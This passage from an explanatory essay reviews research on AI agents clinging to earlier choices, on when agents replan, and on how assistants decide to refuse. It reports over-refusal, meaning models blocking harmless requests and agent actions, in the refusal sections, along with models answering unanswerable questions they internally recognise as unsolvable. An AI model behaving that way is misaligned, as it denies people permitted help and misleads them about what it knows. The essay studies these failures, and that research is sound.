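Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as roughly 15% to 30% in the cases where searching again was right, but their detailed results show gaps of 14 to 39 percentage points for the six general-purpose models. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. "Filter" is a remedy that removes the agent's history, and NIS-8B is a model the researchers trained to resist the bias.

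| Model | Should search again: own search | Outside information | Filter | Should open a page: own search | Outside information | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 | 87 | 76 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68 | 82 | 80 | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 62 | 46 | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 59 | 87 | 98 | 86 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 25 | 72 | 100 | 92 | 91 |
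| Qwen3-Max | 26 | 41 | 51 | 98 | 97 | 100 |
| NIS-8B | 67 | 69 | 73 | 98 | 92 | 92 |

Models were more likely to open a page when the search appeared to be their own, which helped when a page was worth opening and hurt when none was. Apparent ownership raised the threshold for changing course, so models more often failed to change course when they should have (misses) and less often changed course when they shouldn't have (false alarms).

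A standard measure called d′ shows how well a model tells good results from bad ones, regardless of how high it sets its threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.4 in both conditions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 when the results appeared as outside information. So ownership seems to have moved only the threshold in Claude, but also to have made Gemini worse at telling good results from bad ones.

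### What the test can and can't separate

The search results are the same in both conditions, so their quality can't explain the gap. But some results might make a model more sensitive to whether they are presented as its own search or as outside information. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at cases that a model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. In 91.9% of these cases, the model correctly searched again when the results were presented as outside information, but carried on when they were presented as its own search.

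They then tried to predict these differences from 18 surface features of the results, such as how many there were and how many words they shared with the query. The predictions were no better than chance.

This doesn't establish that the models were attached to their queries. Qwen3-Max had written the queries, and the researchers presented them to each tested model as its own. Yet Qwen3-Max, the actual author, had one of the smallest gaps, at 15 points. Agents may also have learned in training that opening a page usually follows a search, and do so out of habit. Repeating the test with a conversation that shows a different agent running the search would help separate habit from ownership.

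We also don't know how often the bias causes mistakes in normal use. Zhang and colleagues examined a GPT-4.1 agent by hand and found that it followed irrelevant results in 24.0% of its searches, which led to wrong conclusions in 13.5% of the subtasks. But they didn't rerun those searches with the history hidden, so the bias may not have caused some of the mistakes.

### Removing the history

The researchers' remedy is to make the decision in a separate context. Their filter takes only the task, the query and the search results from the agent's memory. A model then judges whether the results are relevant, and rewrites the query if they aren't. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished work, which a model reviews in a new session instead of the one that produced it.

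When searching again was the right choice, every general-purpose model scored higher with the filter than when it judged its own search. The gains ranged from 9 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68 for GPT-4o. The filter also preserved most of the correct decisions to open a page, although GPT-4o's score fell from 100% to 91%.

The effect on complete tasks was smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools. It answered 61.8% correctly with the filter and 59.4% without it, a difference of four questions. An agent can often recover from a bad search by running another one, so even a large bias in single decisions may have little effect on the final answer.

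Removing the history can also cause errors. The filter sometimes rejected a page because its summary looked irrelevant, even though the page contained the answer. In one case, the agent needed a figure from deep in a company's annual report, but the search result showed only the report's title and date.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to train the bias out of a model. They first showed Qwen3-8B examples of the right next step after a search, as judged by a stronger model that was given the results as outside information. They then rewarded Qwen3-8B for choosing the right next step itself. When the right step was to search again, the resulting model, NIS-8B, scored 66.9% on its own searches and 68.6% on outside information, so the gap almost disappeared.

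NIS-8B was still about 6 points more likely to open a page correctly when the search was its own. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so we can't tell how much the training reduced the gap. Because the training examples had the same structure as the test, the improvement may not extend to other decisions, such as whether to keep a flight.

### Models that abandon a bad investment

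If models always favoured their earlier choices, they should put more money into a failing project because they had already invested in it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and it is common in people. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for it with a business exercise that researchers had already used with people.

The model played a finance executive at a company that had invested $10 million in one of its two divisions. Five years later, the model had another $20 million to split between them. When the division that got the first investment had done badly, the model gave it about a quarter of the new money, averaging $4.65 million if the model had made the first investment itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

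This is the opposite of escalation, but the two conditions differed in more than who made the first investment. The researchers told the model that its job depended on good judgement when it had made that investment, but not when a predecessor had. They also chose the predecessor's division at random, while the model chose its own.

In another experiment, o4-mini advised an executive who wanted to put more money into a division that had lost money. The model did not support the plan in any of 500 cases. But it also supported reinvestment in only 5.6% of cases where the division had done well, so it may have been reluctant to endorse this kind of plan regardless of the division's results.

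*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) also found almost no effect of past spending. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, one-off decisions such as whether to keep a gym membership after a bad experience. The models were no more likely to continue when they had already paid.

When Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini discuss the investment, the pair escalated in 46.2% of cases if one was in charge and the other only advised, but in 99.2% if they decided as equals. This could mean that agents reinforce each other's commitment, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share of money for one division is 46.2% in the first group and 99.2% in the second, yet 48.7% overall. The overall average should be about 73%, because the groups are almost equal in size. The experiment also had no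 version in which somebody else had made the first investment, so it can't show that ownership caused the escalation.

In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. The character was going through a divorce, had to pay for a child's college, and owned stock options that depended on the division. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the experiment had no comparison without these pressures, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division. The model may have been playing the role well rather than defending a choice of its own.

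### Why do the results differ?

One likely explanation is that the tests involve different kinds of decision. When o4-mini split the money alone, it made something close to a one-stage choice, because it could compare the financial records of both divisions. In IBIS, the model had to give up search results it could see for the unknown results of a better query, much like a booking agent that considers dropping flight A before it has looked up flight B.

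Where the earlier choice appears in the conversation may also matter. He and Liu described past spending as part of the scenario, while IBIS and the study by Kumaran and colleagues put the earlier answer or action in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model the choice was its own has much less effect than putting the choice in one of the model's earlier turns.

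The strength of the evidence probably matters too. Five years of losses are a clear reason to move money elsewhere, whereas the latitude questions gave the model no new evidence unless an adviser commented. But the strength of the evidence can't explain everything, because most models carried on too often in IBIS, even though the irrelevant search results were clear enough for three people to agree on them.

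An experiment could test these explanations together by giving one model several versions of the investment task. The first investment would appear in the model's own turn or in the user's, and the other division's results would be visible or available only on request. If ownership mattered only when those results weren't visible, the missing comparison would be the main problem. If it mattered in both cases, showing the model its alternatives wouldn't be enough to remove the effect.

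The experiment would also need current models. Kumaran and colleagues, Barkett and colleagues, and He and Liu all used models from 2024 or the first half of 2025, as did Zhang and colleagues for most of IBIS. The main exception in IBIS is DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026. Its gap was the smallest of the six general-purpose models but still 14 points, and one model isn't enough to show that the bias is shrinking.

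## When do AI agents replan, and when do they carry on?

The models in IBIS often carried on with a useless search because it appeared to be their own. Over a longer task, inertia also depends on when an agent reconsiders its plan. Researchers were already designing gates for that decision in the 1980s, and they knew that a gate could trigger reconsideration too rarely or too often.

### A filter with an override

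Thinking takes time, and while an agent works out the best thing to do, the world can change and make its calculations obsolete. To address this, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that an agent's existing plans should limit what it thinks about. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting should work out how to get there, and can ignore options that would make it miss the meeting.

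In their design, a compatibility filter checks each new option against the agent's plans. The agent carefully compares the options that fit and drops those that conflict with a plan, unless they trigger a second mechanism, the filter override. The booking agent's filter would discard flight B because the client already has a seat on A. The override might let B through if the airline had moved flight A by more than two hours.

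When the override fires, the agent compares its options but may still keep its plan. The override therefore determines whether the agent considers a change, and the agent decides separately whether to make it. The filter must also use much less computation than the comparison, or it would save nothing.

Bratman and his co-authors illustrate the possible outcomes with an imaginary repair robot called Rosie, which sets out to fix a faulty screen by replacing its picture tube.

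| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had turned the contrast down | Yes | Rosie turns it up and saves a tube |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it | Yes | Rosie repairs it, but the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned, so the thinking was wasted |
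| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Rosie loses nothing |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile change |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would delay important work | No | Rosie fits the worse tube and is still right not to stop |

Someone who looked only at the tubes in the last case would call it a miss. It isn't one once the delay counts.

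Bratman and colleagues argue that no filter can get every case right. An agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well switch without thinking. Designers can only adjust how sensitive the override is. Rosie should reconsider readily if tubes are expensive, because a cheaper fix saves a lot, but should usually carry on if one tube is much like another.

They also suggest that an agent could adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless thinking and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. But wasted thinking is easier to notice than a missed opportunity, so the agent could come to replan too rarely, as can happen when designers tune gates on one-sided records.

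### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how an agent's commitment to its plan affects its performance. Their agents moved around a simulated grid and scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

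Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared and ignored new holes nearby.

A simple model shows why the best policy depends on the rate of change. Suppose that making a new plan costs c points, and that a plan loses r points more at each step than at the step before, starting from zero. An agent that replans every n steps then has an average cost per step of

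c/n + r(n − 1)/2.

If c = 8 and r = 1, an agent loses 8 points per step whether it replans at every step or every sixteen steps. Replanning every four steps loses only 3.5 points per step, the minimum. If the world changes four times as fast (r = 4), the best interval falls to two steps. The best interval is generally about √(2c/r), so it is longer when planning uses more points and shorter when plans go out of date faster.

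### How often should a language model plan?

Paglieri and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In their design, the old plan stands unless the model writes a new one. They define the planning advantage as

expected future reward with a new plan − expected future reward with the old plan.

This is an average over the plans the model might write, so it can be negative if the model plans badly. It tends to grow as the old plan ages, and it jumps after a surprise. Detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones.

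The advantage has to outweigh the extra text, the delay and the instability that replanning causes. They model the cost of instability as

k × planning frequency × (1 − average plan quality),

where k is a constant. An agent that writes perfect plans has no instability cost however often it plans, while a poor planner loses more with every extra plan.

In a test of how planning frequency affects performance, Llama 3.3 70B played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, 100 times on each planning schedule. It scored 0.343 when it never wrote a plan, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used 69 times as much text as never planning and scored almost the same.

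A second test, in which models searched for a target in a partly hidden network, suggests why constant planning hurts. The model that planned at every step doubled back the most, perhaps because it kept changing its plan. Models that never planned also doubled back a lot, so having a plan made behaviour more consistent.

An intermediate planning frequency isn't always best. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network task the more it planned, and best with no plan or a single plan at the start. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy for that model to need planning. In Crafter, the model struggled with constant planning partly because it confused the marker for a plan with markers it had learned for its own reasoning. The best frequency for one model and task is therefore a poor guide to the best frequency for another.

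A fixed schedule also doesn't adapt to what is happening in the game. Models told to plan "only when necessary" often defaulted to planning at every step or never planning. That instruction relies on the model being able to weigh the planning advantage against the drawbacks.

### Teaching a model when to plan

Paglieri and his co-authors therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide when to plan. It learned first from 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, then from rewards it received while playing. The trained model scored 0.387, slightly more than the larger model's best result, and generated 85% less text. A version trained without plans scored 0.298.

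The small model needed the examples to benefit from planning. When it went straight to practice without them, the version that could plan scored 0.210, compared with 0.274 for the version that couldn't. So giving a model the option to replan can make it worse if it hasn't learned how to use plans.

To check whether the trained model changed plans for good reasons, the researchers had another language model judge its games. After both stages of training, the model finished 20% of its plans within 15 steps and appropriately dropped another 41%, compared with 16% and 35% after training on the example games alone. This is modest evidence of better timing. The judge assessed only the new plans the model wrote, so these figures don't cover the moments when it should have replanned but carried on.

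Training can also eliminate replanning almost completely. In early experiments, the researchers penalised invalid actions, long responses and overly frequent planning, and the agents often stopped planning altogether. In another experiment, they loosened the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour during training, and the model then tended to plan only once, at the start of the game.

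But an agent that rarely writes a plan may still change what it does, so counting new plans can overstate inertia. When the researchers penalised each token of planning in a later comparison, the model planned less often and more briefly, yet its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had learned to make good choices without writing its reasoning down.

### When the world doesn't wait

Crafter pauses while the model thinks, so delay does no harm there, but for robots it can be the main drawback of replanning. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots and drones whose planning prompts grow as the task goes on. Longer prompts slow each replan, which delays the robot and can trigger further replanning.

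In one navigation test, the robots completed every task, so the success rate did not reveal that 85.5% of their replans took longer than the 2.5-second limit.

Their solution includes a gate much like the 1988 filter. After a trigger, the robot may replan only if enough steps have passed since its last replan and it has followed its current plan for a minimum time. Repeated failures can override both rules. Combined with a method for shortening the prompt, the gate cut late replans in the navigation test to 4.7% without reducing success. The shorter prompts alone account for much of that improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how well the waiting rules work.

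Waiting rules also guarantee some inertia. If the world changes just after the robot replans, the robot keeps following the outdated plan until the minimum time has passed or enough actions have failed.

### When the plan has plainly failed

Even when an approach fails outright, an agent may not find another. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave language models 830 questions to answer by calling functions, small programs that look things up in databases. The models could search a library of 4,450 functions, and every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The researchers disabled the first relevant function that the model tried and told it, in an error message, that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one.

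GPT-4o answered 60.5% of the questions correctly when everything worked and 38.4% when its first choice failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% to 41.1%. Each of the five main models lost between 36% and 45% of its correct answers. Larger models scored higher overall but weren't clearly better at recovering.

Most of the models looked for an alternative, but in 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in their search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the model never used it. So the failures came more from not finding the alternative than from sticking to the original plan.

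A simpler version of the test supports this explanation. When the prompt listed only the three functions relevant to the question, disabling one of them hardly affected Qwen 2.5. When it listed 81, the model's accuracy after a failure dropped below 40%. When a flight is cancelled, a booking agent would similarly be far more likely to recover with a short list of replacements than with an instruction to find one.

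When the researchers removed every working solution, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. All the models tested are now old, and current agents complete much longer tasks. But the experiment still separates noticing that a plan has failed from finding a replacement, two abilities that an overall success rate combines.

Web pages often give less explicit feedback. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tests three small models on 104 tasks on live websites. Even with a good plan written by a person, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times.

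These agents replan only after they have tried a step several times and a checker has judged that it still isn't complete. One round of replanning substantially improved GPT-5 nano's success rate, which suggests its first plans were often worth replacing, though part of the gain could come from having a second attempt at the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasted the most actions, gained very little, so a new plan may not help an agent that can't carry it out.

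Arike and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, in which an agent moves away from the goal it is supposed to pursue. They found that agents could drift through inaction, by keeping holdings they had acquired for an earlier goal. Even if everything such an agent buys from then on suits its current goal, the old holdings continue to work against it. Keeping them produces no error message, so an agent that reconsiders only after a failure would have no reason to sell them.

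### Knowing that something has changed

Agents can also keep following a plan after noticing the change that made it outdated. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a two-player cooking game. A language model chose multi-step tasks, such as washing plates, while its partner worked on others. If the partner also started washing plates, the model should have switched to another task.

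The researchers counted how often a model that had correctly identified its partner's task still took an action that didn't complement it. In an open kitchen, an existing agent called ProAgent did this at 41% of such decision points. The researchers' own agent, which had a rule for interrupting itself, identified the partner's task about equally well, but its rate was 20%. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the rates were 38% for ProAgent and 28% for the researchers' agent.

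Some of this gap must have causes other than attachment to an old plan. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a grid without showing it its earlier moves. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction anyway, even though it had no earlier plan to stick to. Interrupting the current task is still useful if it gives the model another chance to act on the information it has.

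Goel and his co-authors also tested how much of the benefit came from the interruptions. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent averaged 1,080 points without any estimate of what its partner was doing. Adding the estimate to its prompt raised the average to 1,190, using the estimate only to decide when to interrupt raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. Scores varied widely between games, and the order was different in some other settings, but the results suggest that information helps more when it can lead the agent to reconsider a decision than when it stays in the prompt until the agent next has to choose.

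### Surprise as a trigger

Under the interruption rule, the agent keeps a probability for each task its partner might be doing and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches. If the partner does something very unlikely for the task the agent considers most probable, the agent stops and replans.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that its partner is chopping vegetables and otherwise thinks the partner is washing plates. The partner then walks to the sink, which has a 5% chance if the partner is chopping and a 60% chance if the partner is washing. The probability of chopping falls to

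(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 25%.

The agent has to check for surprise before it updates its estimate. The walk to the sink was very unlikely under the old estimate but is just what the agent would expect under the new one, so a check after the update would find nothing wrong. A booking agent would miss a delay in the same way if it accepted each new departure time as normal before checking.

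Three further conditions prevent needless interruptions. The old estimate must have been stable and confident, the agent must be in the middle of a task, and it must not have replanned very recently.

Goel and colleagues compared this rule with three others. Under the first, the agent replanned every ten steps. Under the second, it replanned whenever the partner finished a task or held a relevant item. Under the third, a separate language model watched the partner and decided whether the agent should replan. The table gives the average reward for each rule, with the number of replans per game in brackets. The partners in each group specialised in different kitchen work.

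| Kitchen and partners | Surprise | Every ten steps | Partner's task or item | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51) | 1,370 (115) | 1,400 (98) |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
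| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

In the first row, the judge triggered 119 replans per game and the surprise rule only 2.0, but both earned about the same reward. In the second row, replanning every ten steps earned about 50% more than the surprise rule, which may have been too strict with those partners.

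The judge shows that letting a language model decide whether to replan doesn't always make an agent stick with its current task. This judge had not chosen that task, so it had no earlier choice of its own to favor. It also decided repeatedly, so even a modest tendency to answer "replan" could add up over a game.

The extra replans did little harm here because the reward doesn't penalize the computing they use. A hundred unnecessary replans would matter much more for a robot with a 2.5-second limit on each one.

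In a third kitchen, where the two players had to coordinate closely, the surprise rule triggered less than one replan per game. The agent still made poor use of correct estimates at 42% of decision points. Replanning every ten steps raised the number of replans to about 80, but the rewards stayed close to zero, so an overly strict surprise rule probably doesn't explain the poor results. The agent probably lacked a good plan to switch to.

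### Which triggers fire too rarely or too often?

An agent that replans only after an error is likely to replan too rarely, because a plan can become a bad one while every step still works, as when Flight A moves to the afternoon. Minimum waiting times and penalties for planning also make agents replan less often.

An agent is likely to replan too often if its trigger responds to events regardless of whether they affect the plan. Examples include replanning at fixed intervals and replanning whenever a partner picks something up. Frequent checks make the problem worse, especially if each replan can replace a good plan with a poor one. An instruction such as "only when necessary" could lead the agent to replan too often or too rarely, so a designer has to check how the model applies it.

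The surprise rule avoids much of this by comparing events with what the agent expected when it chose. A booking agent could do the same by recording that flight A is a good choice only if it lands at least two hours before dinner. The agent would then keep the flight after a ten-minute delay but search again if the flight moved to the afternoon. So far, though, the direct evidence for this kind of trigger comes from one game, in which the agent could predict its partners' behaviour fairly well.

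An agent that replans only when surprised can also miss opportunities. If flight B halves in price, everything the agent assumed about flight A is still true, so it doesn't reconsider. To catch the lower fare, it would need something closer to the override that Bratman and colleagues proposed, such as an alert when the fare for another suitable flight falls below a set price.

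## What changes when a refusal has to be triggered?

Most assistants answer by default, much like an agent that carries on with its plan, and refuse only when they recognise a reason to. A developer can reverse this, so that the assistant refuses unless it can tell that the request is safe. Both defaults give the same response to a plainly harmless or plainly dangerous request, so the choice between them matters most when the assistant can't tell whether a request is safe.

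### One question under two defaults

Suppose 1,000 people ask how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, an adult can safely take in a day. Ten of them are thinking of harming themselves, and four of those ten reveal it in their message. Of the other 990, 300 mention a harmless reason, such as a relative with flu. That leaves 696 people who send only the question, six of whom are at risk.

An assistant that answers by default refuses the four and answers the other 996. It makes six misses, which affect the people at risk. If it declines by default instead, it answers only the 300 and makes 690 misses, where it kept to the default although answering would have been better. Those misses affect people with ordinary headaches.

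The default also changes who is affected by false alarms. A system that answers by default might mistakenly refuse a nurse whose message mentions an overdose, while one that declines by default might mistakenly answer somebody at risk who claims to be a nurse.

Refusing all 696 bare questions is better only if wrongly answering is more than 115 times as bad as wrongly refusing. The ratio could be that high if refusing reliably prevented an overdose, but the packet already states the daily limit, and some people who are refused might guess and take too much. A designer who weighed these harms would treat the 696 questions the same way under either default.

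The assistant could do better than either answering or refusing by stating the limit, warning about exceeding it and saying where to get help. A gate that only chooses between the two can't produce that response.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Early tests of over-refusal used harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest (2023) has 250 of them, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench (2024) used language models to generate 80,000 harmless prompts like these, and found that models that rejected more of the toxic prompts usually also rejected more of the harmless ones.

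A refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a model's judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on biology research prompts and supplements the refusal rate with Youden's J, a standard index of how well a test separates two groups. Here, J is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses 60% of dangerous requests and 50% of harmless ones has a J of 0.10, while a model that refuses fewer of both, 50% and 5% respectively, has a J of 0.45.

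Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often each of five models helped with harmful requests and how often each refused harmless ones, in tests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the models also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety advice.

| Model | Helped with harmful request, no system prompt | Same, on claude.ai | Refused harmless request, no system prompt | Same, on claude.ai |
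|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

With the claude.ai system prompt, all four models helped with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, harmful help fell by 4.86 percentage points and over-refusal rose by 0.34. Harmless requests are far more common, however, so the smaller change can affect many more answers. If one sensitive request in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held, then among 100,000 requests the system prompt would prevent about 5 harmful answers and add about 340 needless refusals, or roughly 70 for each harmful answer prevented.

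Some newer models seem to have reduced one error while increasing the other. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks most often of the models tested, but refused malicious ones least often.

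A model can also make fewer errors of both kinds if it gets better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful with legitimate ones. The model is also less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats, a milder form of over-refusal that a simple count of refusals would miss.

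Over-refusal looks much worse in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether models let an agent's next action proceed or hold it back. Models held back 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed, but allowed only 1.0% of those they should have held back. Nearly half of the 106 cases target over-refusal, so the 28.1% rate probably overstates how often models obstruct ordinary work. Still, proceeding was the right choice in 52.8% of cases, so the models weren't holding back because most of the actions were bad.

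### Replacing the gate with a choice of answers

OpenAI changed how it trains models to refuse requests when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

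The model o3, which had the older training, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a request for instructions. Neither response suited a request whose purpose was unclear. The same uncertainty about purpose forces policy writers to choose between blocking whole subjects, such as virology, and risking the release of dangerous details.

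The new method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give general guidance without the restricted details, or decline with a brief reason and suggest alternatives. In the second stage, it writes its own responses and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

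Both scores run from 0 to 1. A safety score of 1 means the response fully complies with OpenAI's policy, and 0 means a serious violation. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or explaining a refusal well. The table illustrates this with invented scores for one dual-use request.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
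|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus a borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A bare refusal scores almost as low as the dangerous answer, so the model can't do well by refusing whenever it is unsure. It has to compare possible answers, so its decision is closer to a one-stage choice than to a gate. A bias towards the word "yes" or "no" should also matter less, because the model never has to answer a yes/no question.

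The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A response with a mild violation can score higher overall than a fully safe one if it is enough more helpful. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls for borderline content.

### Did safe completion work?

The researchers tested two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, differing only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completion was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on harmless and malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe.

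Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The scale partly explains the large gain for malicious prompts. It gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a response that adds safety advice, so a model could score higher while refusing the same requests.

The human evaluation is more convincing because the reviewers applied their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they rated clearly unsafe. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

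The failures were also less serious. In a separate test on 620 biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of the difference. In the controlled pair, the new training left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

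### The thresholds that remain

Safe completion still needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. OpenAI draws it at "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not specific, practical guidance. Somebody still has to decide how much detail turns an overview into practical guidance.

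The request alone can also still trigger a refusal when a user states a harmful aim. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk, and it applies stricter rules in some areas to users under 18.

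Whether a response counts as harmful also depends on the grader. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to make the injection safer. The grading was deliberately strict and flagged many responses of this kind as harmful because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A grader who gave more weight to reducing harm might have called the same response a good safe completion.

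*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. This reduces the harm of each needless refusal but doesn't make such refusals less frequent.

### Questions that nobody can answer

An assistant may also need to decline because it has no sound answer. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's age or weight. The assistant should ask for them instead of guessing. Answering is again the status quo, so the assistant will answer unless it notices that information is missing.

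*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. The models often answered when they should have abstained, and larger models were hardly better. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers.

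One possible reason is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with known answers. Rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't teach it that some problems have none. Reasoning may therefore not help here, though in Huang's experiments it often reduced the bias toward the word "no". That bias affects how a model expresses a decision, whereas here the model may never consider abstaining.

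*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, but companies still have to choose how readily a model should abstain. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Users might prefer Mythos 5.1 when they can easily check an answer and Mythos 5 when they will act on it immediately.

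### Recognising a problem without acting on it

A model that answers when it shouldn't may have failed to recognise that it shouldn't, or may have recognised this and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds the second failure in reasoning models. Their internal activity differs between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet they often don't tell the user that a problem has no solution.

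Judging harm and deciding to refuse also appear to be partly separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to each. When they strengthened the harmfulness pattern, models treated harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make models refuse without changing their judgement of whether the request was harmful.

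So a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, and more training in recognising harm might not prevent this. It can also help with a request that it represents as harmful. A developer who sees only the final response can't tell whether the error was in recognising harm or in deciding whether to refuse. Similarly, the agents in the previous section correctly identified their partner's task and then duplicated it.

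### Does one refusal lead to another?

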